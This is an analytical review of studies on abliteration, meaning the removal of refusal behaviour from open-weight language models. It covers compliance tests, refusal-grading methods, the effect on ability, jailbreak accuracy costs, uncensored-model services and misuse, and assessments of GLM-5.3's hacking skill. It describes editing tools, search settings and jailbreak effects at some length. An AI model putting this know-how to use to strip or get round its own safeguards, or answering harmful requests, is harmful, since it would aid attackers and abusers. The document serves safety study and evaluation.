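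In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj counted repositories and also tested whether models would comply with unsafe requests. On average, the 20 edited models complied with 80.0% of the requests, and the five unedited models with 19.2%.

DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj revised them. Sokhansanj avoided the public test sets because hobbyists may have trained uncensored models on them. Sokhansanj says there were 50 requests, but the appendix lists 49. The appendix is probably right, because one model's rate is 39%, which matches 19 out of 49 but no whole number out of 50.

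Twelve of the requests are general, with three each for harmful instructions, stereotyping, simple attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and political or historical misinformation. Another 14 concern conduct that EU law restricts, such as manipulative design. The remaining 23 concern Chinese rules, and some ask for things that are legal and harmless elsewhere, such as a poem in praise of Tibetan independence. The 80% therefore includes compliance with harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, but that category has only three requests. Compliance rose least for requests involving bias.

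The two averages also come from different sets of models, and most of the edited ones have no unedited parent in the test. A table in the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* contains three direct comparisons:

| Model | Original complied | Edited version complied | Edited version complied fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 67% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12% | 82% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 41% | 59% | 53% |

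The last column leaves out vague answers, which Sokhansanj counted as partial compliance. The DeepSeek model refused the least before editing and changed the least. One abliterated Llama derivative complied with 35% of the requests, fewer than the unedited DeepSeek model.

Sokhansanj found no relation between a model's size and its compliance. A model with 14 billion parameters ranked sixth, ahead of many larger ones. But the models also differed in the models they were made from, who edited them and how, so the test can't isolate the effect of size. It also included no edited model smaller than 14 billion parameters, although 8 billion is the most common size in Sokhansanj's catalogue. A 2026 test of 24 open models, cited by Young, is better evidence because it used one editing method throughout. Its results also depended on the model rather than its size.

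The preprint, from September 2025, gives lower averages of 74.1% for edited models and 18.8% for unedited ones. The visible difference is the language model that judged the answers. Sokhansanj used a DeepSeek model based on Llama for the preprint and OpenAI's GPT-5 for the published paper. In between, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers by hand and compared five possible judges with those labels. The old judge agreed with the hand labels on whether an answer complied 89.0% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed 99.7% of the time. The rise from 74.1% to 80.0% amounts to about 58 of the edited models' 980 answers, so the old judge's 11% error rate could easily account for it. The published paper doesn't explain the change. In January 2026, the journal also printed a two-page notice on *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that is worth checking before quoting these figures.

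### Willing models and useful answers

Tech Against Terrorism (2026), an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, launched a benchmark at the United Nations on 1 July 2026. Its pilot separates uplift from a model's disposition, meaning which requests it will comply with, for whom and on what pretext. A compliance rate does not distinguish the two. A model that readily gives confident but nonsensical answers has a bad disposition but provides no uplift.

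The pilot tested 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, on 26 of the 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism that its makers had listed. Each request came in three versions: one with an openly harmful purpose, one with no stated purpose, and one framed as a researcher's question. Models had one chance to answer each request, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick them. The makers graded nearly 2,500 answers, about 90 per model.

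Models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content. Changing only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations.

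Two of the 27 models were edited models that hobbyists had published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. These scores are consistent with Sokhansanj's result, and the requests were more uniformly dangerous. However, two models are a very small sample, and the scores measure only whether the models comply.

To measure uplift, the makers used software to run equivalent web searches, then graded how much each answer added to what a competent person could have found in a similar time. They judged that about a third of all answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

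Comparing answers with search results is better than counting refusals, but it depends on how well the software searches and on the graders' expertise. The threshold of "at least one answer" is also easy to meet when each model gives about 90. The pilot measured the information in the answers but not what a person could do with it, since nobody tried to carry anything out. Most of the models in the pilot were unedited, so much of the uplift it found came from models whose refusals were still in place. This makes it harder to say how much the editing adds.

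### What counts as a refusal

Suppose someone asks an edited model how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. Here are four invented answers, with the grades each would probably get under different scoring methods.

| Answer | Phrase matching | Judge of refusals | Useful to a burglar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | refusal | refusal | no |
| Two paragraphs on the history of padlocks and the value of patience | no refusal | no refusal | no |
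| A confident method that opens no real lock | no refusal | no refusal | no |
| A working method, then "I cannot recommend this without the owner's permission" | refusal | no refusal | yes |

Heretic uses phrase matching to guide its search because it is fast and takes little compute, but phrase matching misclassifies the last answer. The judge classifies the refusals roughly correctly but counts two useless answers as successes, an error that only a grader who knows about locks would catch.

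Phrase matching and the judge give roughly the same refusal rate, on average, for the short openings that Heretic reads. But when Young compared them on edited models' whole answers, of up to 512 tokens, phrase matching counted 8.4 percentage points more refusals, mainly because edited models add disclaimers late in answers that otherwise comply. The gap was about twice as wide for eight edited models that other people had published on Hugging Face, with refusal rates of 22.9% by phrase matching and 6.4% by the judge.

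Raw agreement between two graders can be misleading when nearly all the answers fall into one class. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each grader calls 10% of answers refusals, they agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Actual agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.44.

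Phrase matching agrees with human labels with a kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.61 for WildGuard, the judge Young used, and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned for the task. Young takes these figures from SORRY-Bench, a test set for refusals. They don't show how well the methods work on edited models, whose answers often mix warning and compliance in odd ways. In Young's data, phrase matching and WildGuard agreed less on the edited models' answers (kappa 0.39) than on the original models' (0.73).

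A second automatic judge agreed with WildGuard much better, at 0.82, but both judges could make the same mistakes, and Young had no human labels to check them against. WildGuard's developer also makes the OLMo models, two of which are in the study, and trained them partly on WildGuard's data. This overlap is less of a concern because the second judge gave a similar result for those two models.

Of the tests described here, only Sokhansanj's compared a judge's labels with human labels on edited models' answers. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the human labels only 68.3% of the time on whether an answer complied. GPT-5 matched the exact category for 298 of the 300 answers, on a scale that separates several kinds of refusal. But Sokhansanj wrote the scale and was the only person to apply it, and a second labeller might have disagreed with GPT-5 more often.

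None of these methods checks that an answer works. Among the answers from Young's larger edited models in which WildGuard found no refusal, another classifier judged 75.1% harmful. The rest presumably included evasions, harmless replies and some classifier errors. Young also cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which removing one direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

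### Are newer models harder to edit?

The developer of ARA, Heretic's default method, claimed that removing directions works poorly on the latest models. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family, 9 to 23 months apart. The models in four pairs have 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth pair is Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B.

Young edited every model with ARA and with three methods based on directions: the plain difference of averages, Heretic's standard version with the projection and restored row lengths, and a version that removes several directions. Young also used a fourth direction-based method on the small pair. Each search tried 100 versions of the edit, and Young kept the one with the fewest refusals among those whose KL divergence from the original, measured on the first token, was at most 0.1. On one data-centre graphics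 processor, a typical search for the larger models took 18 minutes with a direction-based method and 81 minutes with ARA.

The final test used 972 harmful prompts that were not used in the search, with WildGuard as the judge. Of these, 772 came from four public test sets, and Young compiled the other 200, which were requests for malicious code. The arrows in the table point from the older release to the newer one.

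| Pair | Refusals before editing | Change in refusals left by direction-based edits | Refusals left by ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8% → 89.9% | +10.7 points | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma | 88.3% → 89.3% | +4.7 points | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo | 83.2% → 84.1% | +36.9 points | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small | 55.7% → 73.6% | −1.2 points | 4.9% → 4.2% |
| Small Qwen pair | 72.1% → 88.5% | +17.3 points | 4.7% → 18.9% |

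The newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than the older ones after direction-based edits, and between 26 points less and 34 points more after ARA. The newer model appeared to resist the removal of directions in the OLMo pair but not in the Mistral Small pair, so testing only one of these pairs would lead to a different conclusion than testing only the other. None of the four larger pairs had a newer model that kept more refusal under every method.

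The method could matter more than the model's age. On Gemma 4, removing the plain difference of averages left refusals at 90.1%, slightly above the unedited model's rate, while ARA cut them to 0.6%. A tester who used only the first method would have called Gemma 4 extremely resistant to refusal removal.

Some of the newer models also refused more before anyone edited them. The newer Mistral Small started 18 points higher than its predecessor, but direct editing brought both to about the same level, so whatever training produced the extra refusals didn't make them harder to remove.

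The choice of prompts mattered too. Gemma's increase of 4.7 points under direction-based edits is an average of two opposite results. Refusals fell by 6.8 points on the public test sets and rose by 49.3 points on the malicious-code requests:

$$\frac{772 \times (-6.8) + 200 \times 49.3}{972} \approx 4.7.$$

Without the 200 prompts that Young compiled, the newer Gemma would have looked easier to edit.

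The OLMo result is the strongest evidence for the developer's claim. With Heretic's standard direction-based method, the refusal rate was 3.6% on the older model and 65.0% on the newer one. The average increase for the pair also appeared in both groups of prompts. The uneven gains in the OLMo design could have contributed to the gap, but it was still 57 points after Young corrected the direction-based method for them on both models. It is unknown why the newer OLMo resists these edits. The two releases differ in attention design and training, and Young didn't test which difference mattered.

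### How much one search can tell

Heretic's search begins with random settings, so running it twice can produce two different edits. Young ran each search on the larger models only once. On the small pair, Young repeated all ten searches with a new random start, and the remaining refusal rate changed every time, by a median of 9.4 points and in one case by 25.2. ARA left 14.2 points more refusal on the newer small model than on the older one in the first round, but the difference was zero in the second.

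From these repeats, Young estimated that a single result has a standard deviation of about 9.15 points. The difference between two results varies more, by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and a common rule of thumb is to trust only differences larger than twice that amount:

$$2 \times \sqrt{2} \times 9.15 \approx 25.9 \text{ points}.$$

Five of the 16 comparisons on the larger pairs (four methods on four pairs) pass, though the 26.0-point drop for ARA on Gemma passes only narrowly. If the random variation instead shrinks as the refusal rate approaches 0% or 100%, which is also plausible, only the OLMo result with Heretic's standard method passes. Ten repeats are too few to show which assumption is better, and both depend on models of 22 to 32 billion parameters varying as much as the two small ones.

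The apparent failure of ARA on the newer Qwen is especially doubtful. Someone else applied ARA to the same model with the same default settings, and their version refused 26.4% of the prompts, while Young's refused 40.4%.

Across the four larger pairs, direction-based edits left an average of 12.8 points more refusal on the newer models, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5. The interval is compatible with newer models being much harder to edit or somewhat easier. More searches would narrow the uncertainty about each pair, but there would still be only four pairs.

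Young's figures also depend on the limits placed on the search, and people outside the study who worked without those limits got lower refusal rates. Young tested eight published edits, and four refused less than Young's own best edit of the same model. One edit of the newer Qwen refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best. For the newer OLMo, which had looked the most resistant to direction-based edits, one published edit refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. These edits changed the models' output more than Young's did, but their average scores on tests of ability stayed within a point of the originals'.

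## Tests of what refusal removal does to a model's abilities

Removing a model's refusals can give users access to an ability the model already had, damage that ability or, in principle, add a new one. Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of some kind of request and succeeds at a share $q$ of those it attempts. Its overall success rate is then

$$S = (1-r)\,q.$$

Better access lowers the refusal rate $r$, while a change in ability raises or lowers $q$, the success rate on requests the model doesn't refuse. If a model refuses 80% of requests and succeeds at half of the rest, its overall success rate is 10%. An edit that removes all the refusals but cuts $q$ from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the overall rate to 30%, even though the model has become less capable.

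Nobody can observe $q$ on requests the original model refuses, so most researchers look for damage on ordinary exam questions, which the original model does answer, and assume that the results carry over to the refused requests.

### Scores on ordinary exams

Young ran five tests on the 42 edited models from the comparison of older and newer releases. The tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics, following instructions and two kinds of programming problem. The average change from the original model ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Differences of one or two points are within the noise, so many of these edits did no measurable damage, and none clearly improved a model.

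Some edits did far more harm. Young made four extra edits that corrected for the uneven gains in the Gemma and OLMo designs. After this kind of edit, Gemma 4 lost 21.4 points on average and 53 on one of the programming tests, and the older OLMo lost 8.1 on average. Both edits had passed Young's limit on first-token KL divergence. Across 56 edited models, first-token divergence did not correlate with the change in test scores (−0.03), but divergence measured over whole answers did (−0.48). A low first-token divergence in Heretic's search is therefore poor evidence that a model has kept its abilities.

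Gemma 4 itself doesn't seem to be the problem. ARA removed almost all of its refusals and cost no more than 4.2 points.

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), an earlier study, compared four refusal-removal tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Of its three tests, school mathematics was the most sensitive to refusal removal. Depending on the tool and the model, results on that test ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8 points, about a quarter of the original score.

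Hobbyists also test each other's work. For Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, one hobbyist compared twelve edited versions of the same Google model on 13 tasks. Ten were abliterated, and two used small fine-tuned adapters. Several lost less than two points on most tasks, while the worst lost 22.4 on a hard version of MMLU. Seven less damaged abliterated versions answered more of the harmful test requests than the worst one did, so removing refusals doesn't require heavy damage, at least on this model.

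The same test also casts doubt on a Reddit user's claim that models edited with Heretic are "socially lobotomized". Even the worst version lost an average of only 2.6 points on everyday reasoning tasks, compared with 12.0 on academic ones. However, one Heretic version lost 16.9 points on recognising sarcasm.

Gemma 4 12B works through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before it answers, and some edits made it think in circles until it ran out of tokens. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the results were:

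| Version | Correct overall | Never finished | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 7.6% | 88.7% |
| Most compliant edit | 66.9% | 24.0% | 88.0% |
| Most damaged edit | 53.1% | 38.2% | 86.0% |

Abliterlitics concludes from the last column that the most compliant version kept its mathematical ability and lost only its stability. This is probably too generous. Models are likely to get stuck in loops on the harder problems, so the answers that the edited versions finish may come from an easier set. A user who gets no answer also has little reason to care whether the model lost ability or stability, although trying again might help if it was stability.

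### A crude edit and a careful one

In 2026 an author on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, compared the original 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with the edited version that has about 216,000 downloads. The edited version is a useful case because its producer calls its editing method crude.

The score fell only slightly on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, from 84.4% to 83.8%, but it fell more on TruthfulQA. In one version of TruthfulQA, a model has to rate the single true answer to a question above several false ones. The original model got 329 of 817 questions right (40.3%), and the edited model got 282 (34.5%). Under a second scoring method, based on how much probability the model gives to true answers, the score fell from 58.3% to 51.4%.

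The author bet that about three quarters of the TruthfulQA loss came from a poorly done edit. The producer had chosen the refusal direction by a rule of thumb, without checking its effects. So for a second post, the author edited the original model again using Arditi and colleagues' procedure, which screens candidate directions for side effects.

| Model | TruthfulQA, questions right | TruthfulQA, probability score | Refusals of 39 harmful prompts |
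|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 329 of 817 | 58.4% | 35 |
| Crude edit | 282 of 817 | 51.3% | 7 |
| Careful edit | 288 of 817 | 52.2% | 0 |

The carefully edited model answered only six more questions correctly than the crudely edited one, and it recovered about an eighth of the loss on the probability score. The probability scores differ slightly from those in the first post because the author used different software. The bet was wrong, and the author concluded that about 88% of the loss came from abliteration itself.

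The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both edits removed a single averaged direction and differed mainly in how that direction was chosen. On a much smaller Gemma model, Wollschläger and colleagues nearly halved the drop in TruthfulQA score by finding the direction differently. The careful edit also removed more refusals than the crude one, and might have harmed the model's abilities less if it had stopped at seven refusals.

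All twelve Gemma versions lost points on TruthfulQA's probability score, from 1.6 to 17.2. Among the four abliterated versions with the smallest losses, the loss rose with compliance. The version that answered 46% of harmful requests lost 2.0 points, and those that answered 69%, 73% and 86% lost 3.1, 4.2 and 4.6. Perhaps removing refusals always lowers this score somewhat and a bad edit lowers it further. That would reconcile the results above, but four versions of one model are weak evidence for it.

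Scoring all three Qwen models took 21 minutes and cost $1.20, so uploaders could easily publish figures like these with their models.

### Stock picks with nothing to refuse

An edit can also change a model's leanings on topics unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with 21,600 predictions about share prices. The models played the research director of a simulated fund and predicted whether a Warsaw-listed stock would go up or down, given a fixed set of analysts' briefs and a debate. Weekly price movements are close to a coin flip, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their leanings more than their skill.

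The test used an original and an abliterated version of two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with both edits by the same producer. Each of the four models made five predictions for each of 60 stocks in each of 18 weeks:

$$4 \times 60 \times 18 \times 5 = 21{,}600.$$

The originals didn't refuse once, so the edit had no refusals to remove.

The edited models still predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Both models in each pair received the same evidence, and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell, so a rising market can't explain it. The edited models' optimism did not improve their forecasting, and no version beat simply holding the market.

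When asked for one sentence of truth against their own decision, both edited models wrote more and used fewer words of doubt. Fafuła settled on the list of such words only after the run, so this finding is exploratory. On a scale from 0 to 1, average stated confidence rose by 0.109 in the edited Qwen and fell by 0.008 in the edited Gemma. Fafuła considers this reversal the most surprising result, but Gemma's average fell so little that it could be described about as well as hardly changed.

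These shifts would change the decisions someone gets from an edited model, but they are not access, loss or gain as the formula above uses those terms. The edited models produced valid answers every time, and the edited Qwen scored the same as the original on checks of how well it followed the instructions.

It is less certain that removing refusal caused the optimism. Fafuła didn't include a control edit, such as removing a random direction, to show whether any disturbance of similar size has the same effect. The study covers one producer, one role and one language, Polish, and the producer's exact method isn't public. The edited Gemma also came with an outdated prompt template that garbled the instructions, so Fafuła had to discard a complete run and repeat it with the original model's template. People who download an edited model may therefore notice changes that the edited weights didn't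 cause.

### Compliance and competence

Two security studies look more directly at what users gain when refusals disappear. David and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, used three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their 60 prompts included 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and ten requests for misuse. The researchers changed the models in several ways and averaged the results:

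| Condition | Refusals of defensive tasks | Score on defensive tasks | Compliance with misuse requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions removed | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on defensive tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction made the models far more willing to help with misuse but scarcely better at security work. It is tempting to conclude that they became willing without being able. However, the two columns concern different requests, and the originals refused few of the defensive tasks to begin with. If refused tasks score zero, the originals' score on the tasks they attempted was

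$$q = \frac{0.46}{1-0.17} \approx 0.55.$$

With refusals at 0.11 and no change in $q$, the expected score is 0.89 × 0.55 ≈ 0.49, close to the 0.50 that David and Gervais measured. Fewer refusals alone would produce about the same small improvement. The misuse requests were scored only on whether the models complied, not on the quality of the answers. The models complied in 14 of 30 cases, up from 3.

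The scores are also not robust. In a pilot with fewer prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the defensive score of all three Qwen models. Removing a random direction gave nearly the same score, which is another reason to give little weight to a difference of 0.04.

Only fine-tuning appears to have added ability. Even if the original models had refused nothing, their $q$ would have given a score of only about 0.55, while the fine-tuned models reached 0.87 after training on 240 examples. Part of that gain may come from learning to give the kind of answer the scoring rules reward. When David and Gervais ran the repaired code on four further tasks, the original model passed one. The fine-tuned model passed two, as did the model with four refusal directions removed.

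In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) chose a task that some models refuse outright. They asked three sizes of a Qwen coding model to rewrite 70 safe Python programs so that each contained a common database security flaw. They wanted training data for programs that detect such flaws. They ran every prompt three times on the original and abliterated versions of each model, for 1,260 outputs. Three automatic checkers screened the code, and two of the researchers reviewed everything that a checker flagged.

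| Model | Programs | Refused by original | Success, original | Success, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 20 longer | 0.0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3 billion | 50 shorter | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7 billion | 20 longer | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7 billion | 50 shorter | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14 billion | 20 longer | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14 billion | 50 shorter | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

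The smallest model rarely refused, so there were few refusals for the edit to remove. Both before and after the edit, it often copied the safe program and only added a comment, or changed the wrong part. The largest model appeared unable to do this task before the edit, but nearly always succeeded afterward.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model come closest to a direct test of whether $q$ changed. On the longer programs, the original attempted 16 of 60 rewrites and succeeded in 13, or 81%. The edited version attempted all 60 and succeeded in 54, or 90%. Because the original made only 16 attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. The requests that the original accepted may also have differed in difficulty from those it refused.

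This is good evidence that refusal can hide an ability and that removing refusal doesn't supply a missing one, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of model size in general. Carleo and colleagues tested only one family of models, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions did about equally well, probably because the task was easy for both. A competent programmer can also plant a familiar flaw in a short program unaided, so a 97% success rate doesn't imply much uplift.

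### Measuring ability behind a refusal

One way around the difficulty of observing $q$ is to make a model refuse something harmless. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, did this with subjects such as school mathematics, where the correct answers are known and the untouched model's score is available for comparison. They then used jailbreaks, meaning attacks that get a model to answer despite its refusal training or instructions, and measured the share of its usefulness that was lost:

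$$\text{tax} = \frac{q_{\text{before}} - q_{\text{after}}}{q_{\text{before}}}.$$

If a model solves 90% of problems before it is trained to refuse them, and 45% of those it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. Young notes that some jailbreaks cut accuracy by as much as 92%, so the answers they produce can be nearly worthless. These results don't apply directly to abliteration, because many jailbreaks disguise the request and the model has to decode it, whereas an edited model gets the question in plain words. The same design would work for edited models, though, and using it would be better than assuming that exam scores carry over to questions the model used to refuse.

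*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks and found that more capable models generally lost a smaller share of their accuracy.

### The same edit on a stronger model

If an edit mostly gives access to what a model can already do, its danger depends mainly on the model being edited. The same procedure may expose little in a 3-billion-parameter model but a great deal in a better one, even if the editing tools never improve. The models available to edit are improving. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which leading open-weight models matched the computer-security skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

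The relevant measure is a model's ability at the dangerous task, which can differ from its general ability. If a developer filtered the necessary knowledge out of the training data, a model could do well on general benchmarks and still have little dangerous knowledge for refusal removal to expose.

Evidence against the inference would include an edited model clearly beating its original on tasks the original never refused, in repeated runs and by more than an edit along a random direction achieves. That would mean the edit had added ability. No abliteration result described here comes close, and Young's largest average gain was 0.9 points.

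The exam results show little sign that refusal removal does more damage to stronger models. If it did, edited versions of stronger models could end up no better at dangerous tasks than edited versions of weaker ones. But Young's largest models have 32 billion parameters, and the best open-weight models are many times bigger.

Long tasks are the most plausible place for such damage to appear. If an edit lowers a model's reliability from 99% to 97% per step, a single-question exam will hardly register the change. Over 50 steps that must all succeed, the chance of finishing falls from about 61% to 22%:

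$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61, \qquad 0.97^{50} \approx 0.22.$$

The Gemma versions whose reasoning looped suggest that edits can cause this kind of unreliability. Comparing edited and original models as agents on long, harmless tasks would show how often it happens.

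## Reports of misuse

An edited model that answers a dangerous request in a test hasn't harmed anyone. To blame refusal removal for a crime, an investigator would need to know that the criminal used a language model, that someone had removed its refusals, and that the original model would not have helped. Researchers have published much about programs that might help someone do harm, less about services advertised for that purpose, and very little about actual attacks.

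### Programs built on uncensored models

10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs that people build on uncensored models. Of 44,705 candidate projects, 1,643 used an uncensored model, recommended one or offered one by default. Of these, 37% were general-purpose chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were programs for processing documents. The rest included role-play, fiction and coding tools.

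10a Labs classed 411 of the projects (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. It classed none as harmless, although a program that summarises the user's own documents presumably is harmless in most cases. Its definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a lot of erotic fiction. The projects include 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so even if all of those were classed as malicious, at least 145 of the 411 would have to be something else.

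10a Labs relied on a single unchecked pass by a language model, as it did for its model counts, so the true share could be well above or below 25%. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals spent seven days reviewing 1,045 GitHub projects, found 229 that ran on uncensored models, and judged 14 of those (6%) malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling, including one that imitates Hitler. None was for hacking, which the team also looked for. Malicious projects may have become more common since then, but the gap could equally be due to the different definitions and search terms.

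Publishing a program is also not an attack, and most of these programs attracted little interest. The 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. One developer published two tools aimed at attackers, which had 201 and 25 stars. Both add instructions and an interface to an existing uncensored model without altering it further. Another 110 projects mention the messaging app Telegram, where a bot lets people chat with an uncensored model they couldn't have set up themselves.

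Developers started about 30 of these programs a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Easier refusal removal may not have caused the increase, which began in mid-2025, months before Heretic came out. 10a Labs attributes the increase to Ollama, which made uncensored models easy to install. Ollama appears in the documentation of 43% of the projects, while 14% refer to direct downloads from Hugging Face.

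Thirty percent of the projects use a single family of fine-tuned models, which Ollama's registry offers by name. Only 109 projects (7%) use models from the most prolific producer of abliterated models, though these projects have 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total. So abliteration seems to matter for some of the more popular projects, but most developers probably took whichever uncensored model was easiest to install.

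### Services for sale

A service with paying customers is better evidence of use than a GitHub project. Lin and colleagues found 853 web services that advertised uncensored AI, of which 188 appeared to generate text. They could identify the models behind 65 of these, and 52 of the 65 offered at least one model on the researchers' list of uncensored models.

The researchers identified the models in three ways. Some services let customers choose a model on a settings page, and others had forums where users and developers discussed which models were running. For the rest, the researchers watched the traffic between their own browser and the service, which sometimes contained the model's name. They identified models from traffic for 58% of the 52 services. This is fairly good evidence, because a service has little reason to put a false name where customers rarely look. However, 37 of the services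 also offered closed models or models with safeguards, so a particular conversation may not have involved an uncensored model.

Many services offered more than one thing. Erotic role-play was the most common offering (37 services), followed by uncensored chat (15), hacking and malicious code (10) and erotic storytelling (8). In their model descriptions, uploaders also advertise role-play more often than offensive cybersecurity, with 3,446 models on Lin and colleagues' list advertised for the former and 413 for the latter.

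Lin and colleagues count every category except plain uncensored chat as malicious, which gives 43 malicious services. This definition is broad, since erotic fiction about adults is legal in many countries. But they also found that 29 of the 37 role-play services included characters that customers could use for fantasies of child sexual abuse. One such service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it offered prompts of this kind. Its operators had begun removing these prompts, and users had responded by disguising new ones. The service had also renamed its open models to hide their origin. This is the most serious misuse in the study with evidence of both a real service and real customers, at least 183 of whom had said they were paying.

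There is less evidence on hacking. The ten services displayed sample requests for attack code on their home pages, but Lin and colleagues studied what the services offered, not how customers used them. They also collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums, of which 32 concerned uncensored models. Twenty of these promoted applications, and most of the others gave advice on building a free equivalent at home.

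One of those applications was WormGPT, a chatbot that its seller began advertising to criminals in 2023. The seller said it ran on GPT-J, but sellers on criminal forums have obvious reasons to mislead people. Even if the claim is true, WormGPT would not be an example of refusal removal, because GPT-J never had any refusals to remove.

The three uncensored models that the web services offered most often all date from 2023, before hobbyists began abliterating models. Their developers uncensored them through fine-tuning and merging. The study is therefore decent evidence that people build illicit services on uncensored models, but almost no evidence that abliteration made those services possible.

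### GLM-5.3 and its assessors

The models behind these services were mostly small or old. In August 2026 a much stronger model became available to edit. The Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai had trained it to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai considered the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

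Anthropic, the American developer of the closed Claude models, published its own tests on 29 September. Five months earlier, it had announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but given access only to trusted defenders, because the model could build complete exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program) on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3, which anyone can now download, has similarly strong abilities. It also accepts that defenders can benefit from them.

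Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the figures. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit known bugs in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.129 \times 0.871}{410}} \approx 0.023,$$

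or 2.3 percentage points. The gap of 1.5 points is smaller than that, so this test can't tell the two models apart. On a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic reads this as a threshold that GLM-5.3 has crossed, though four successes are not many to go on.

The working sessions with Anthropic's researchers are harder to dismiss. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack in eight hours, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

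Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and, as Vonk notes, the post ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. An assessment from someone who doesn't sell models is therefore useful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published one on 17 September, and it called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". But it also put the model about four months behind the best American ones, and its scores look very different from Anthropic's:

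| | Anthropic | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench | 12.2% | 61.1% |
| Model used for comparison | 13.7% (Mythos Preview) | 100% (best US score) |
| Method of counting | complete exploits, as a share of all attempts | best of three attempts, with credit for partial success |

In CAISI's tests on another benchmark, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% and the best American model scored 44.4%. Anthropic's post gives the impression that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up, but CAISI's assessment suggests it was well behind.

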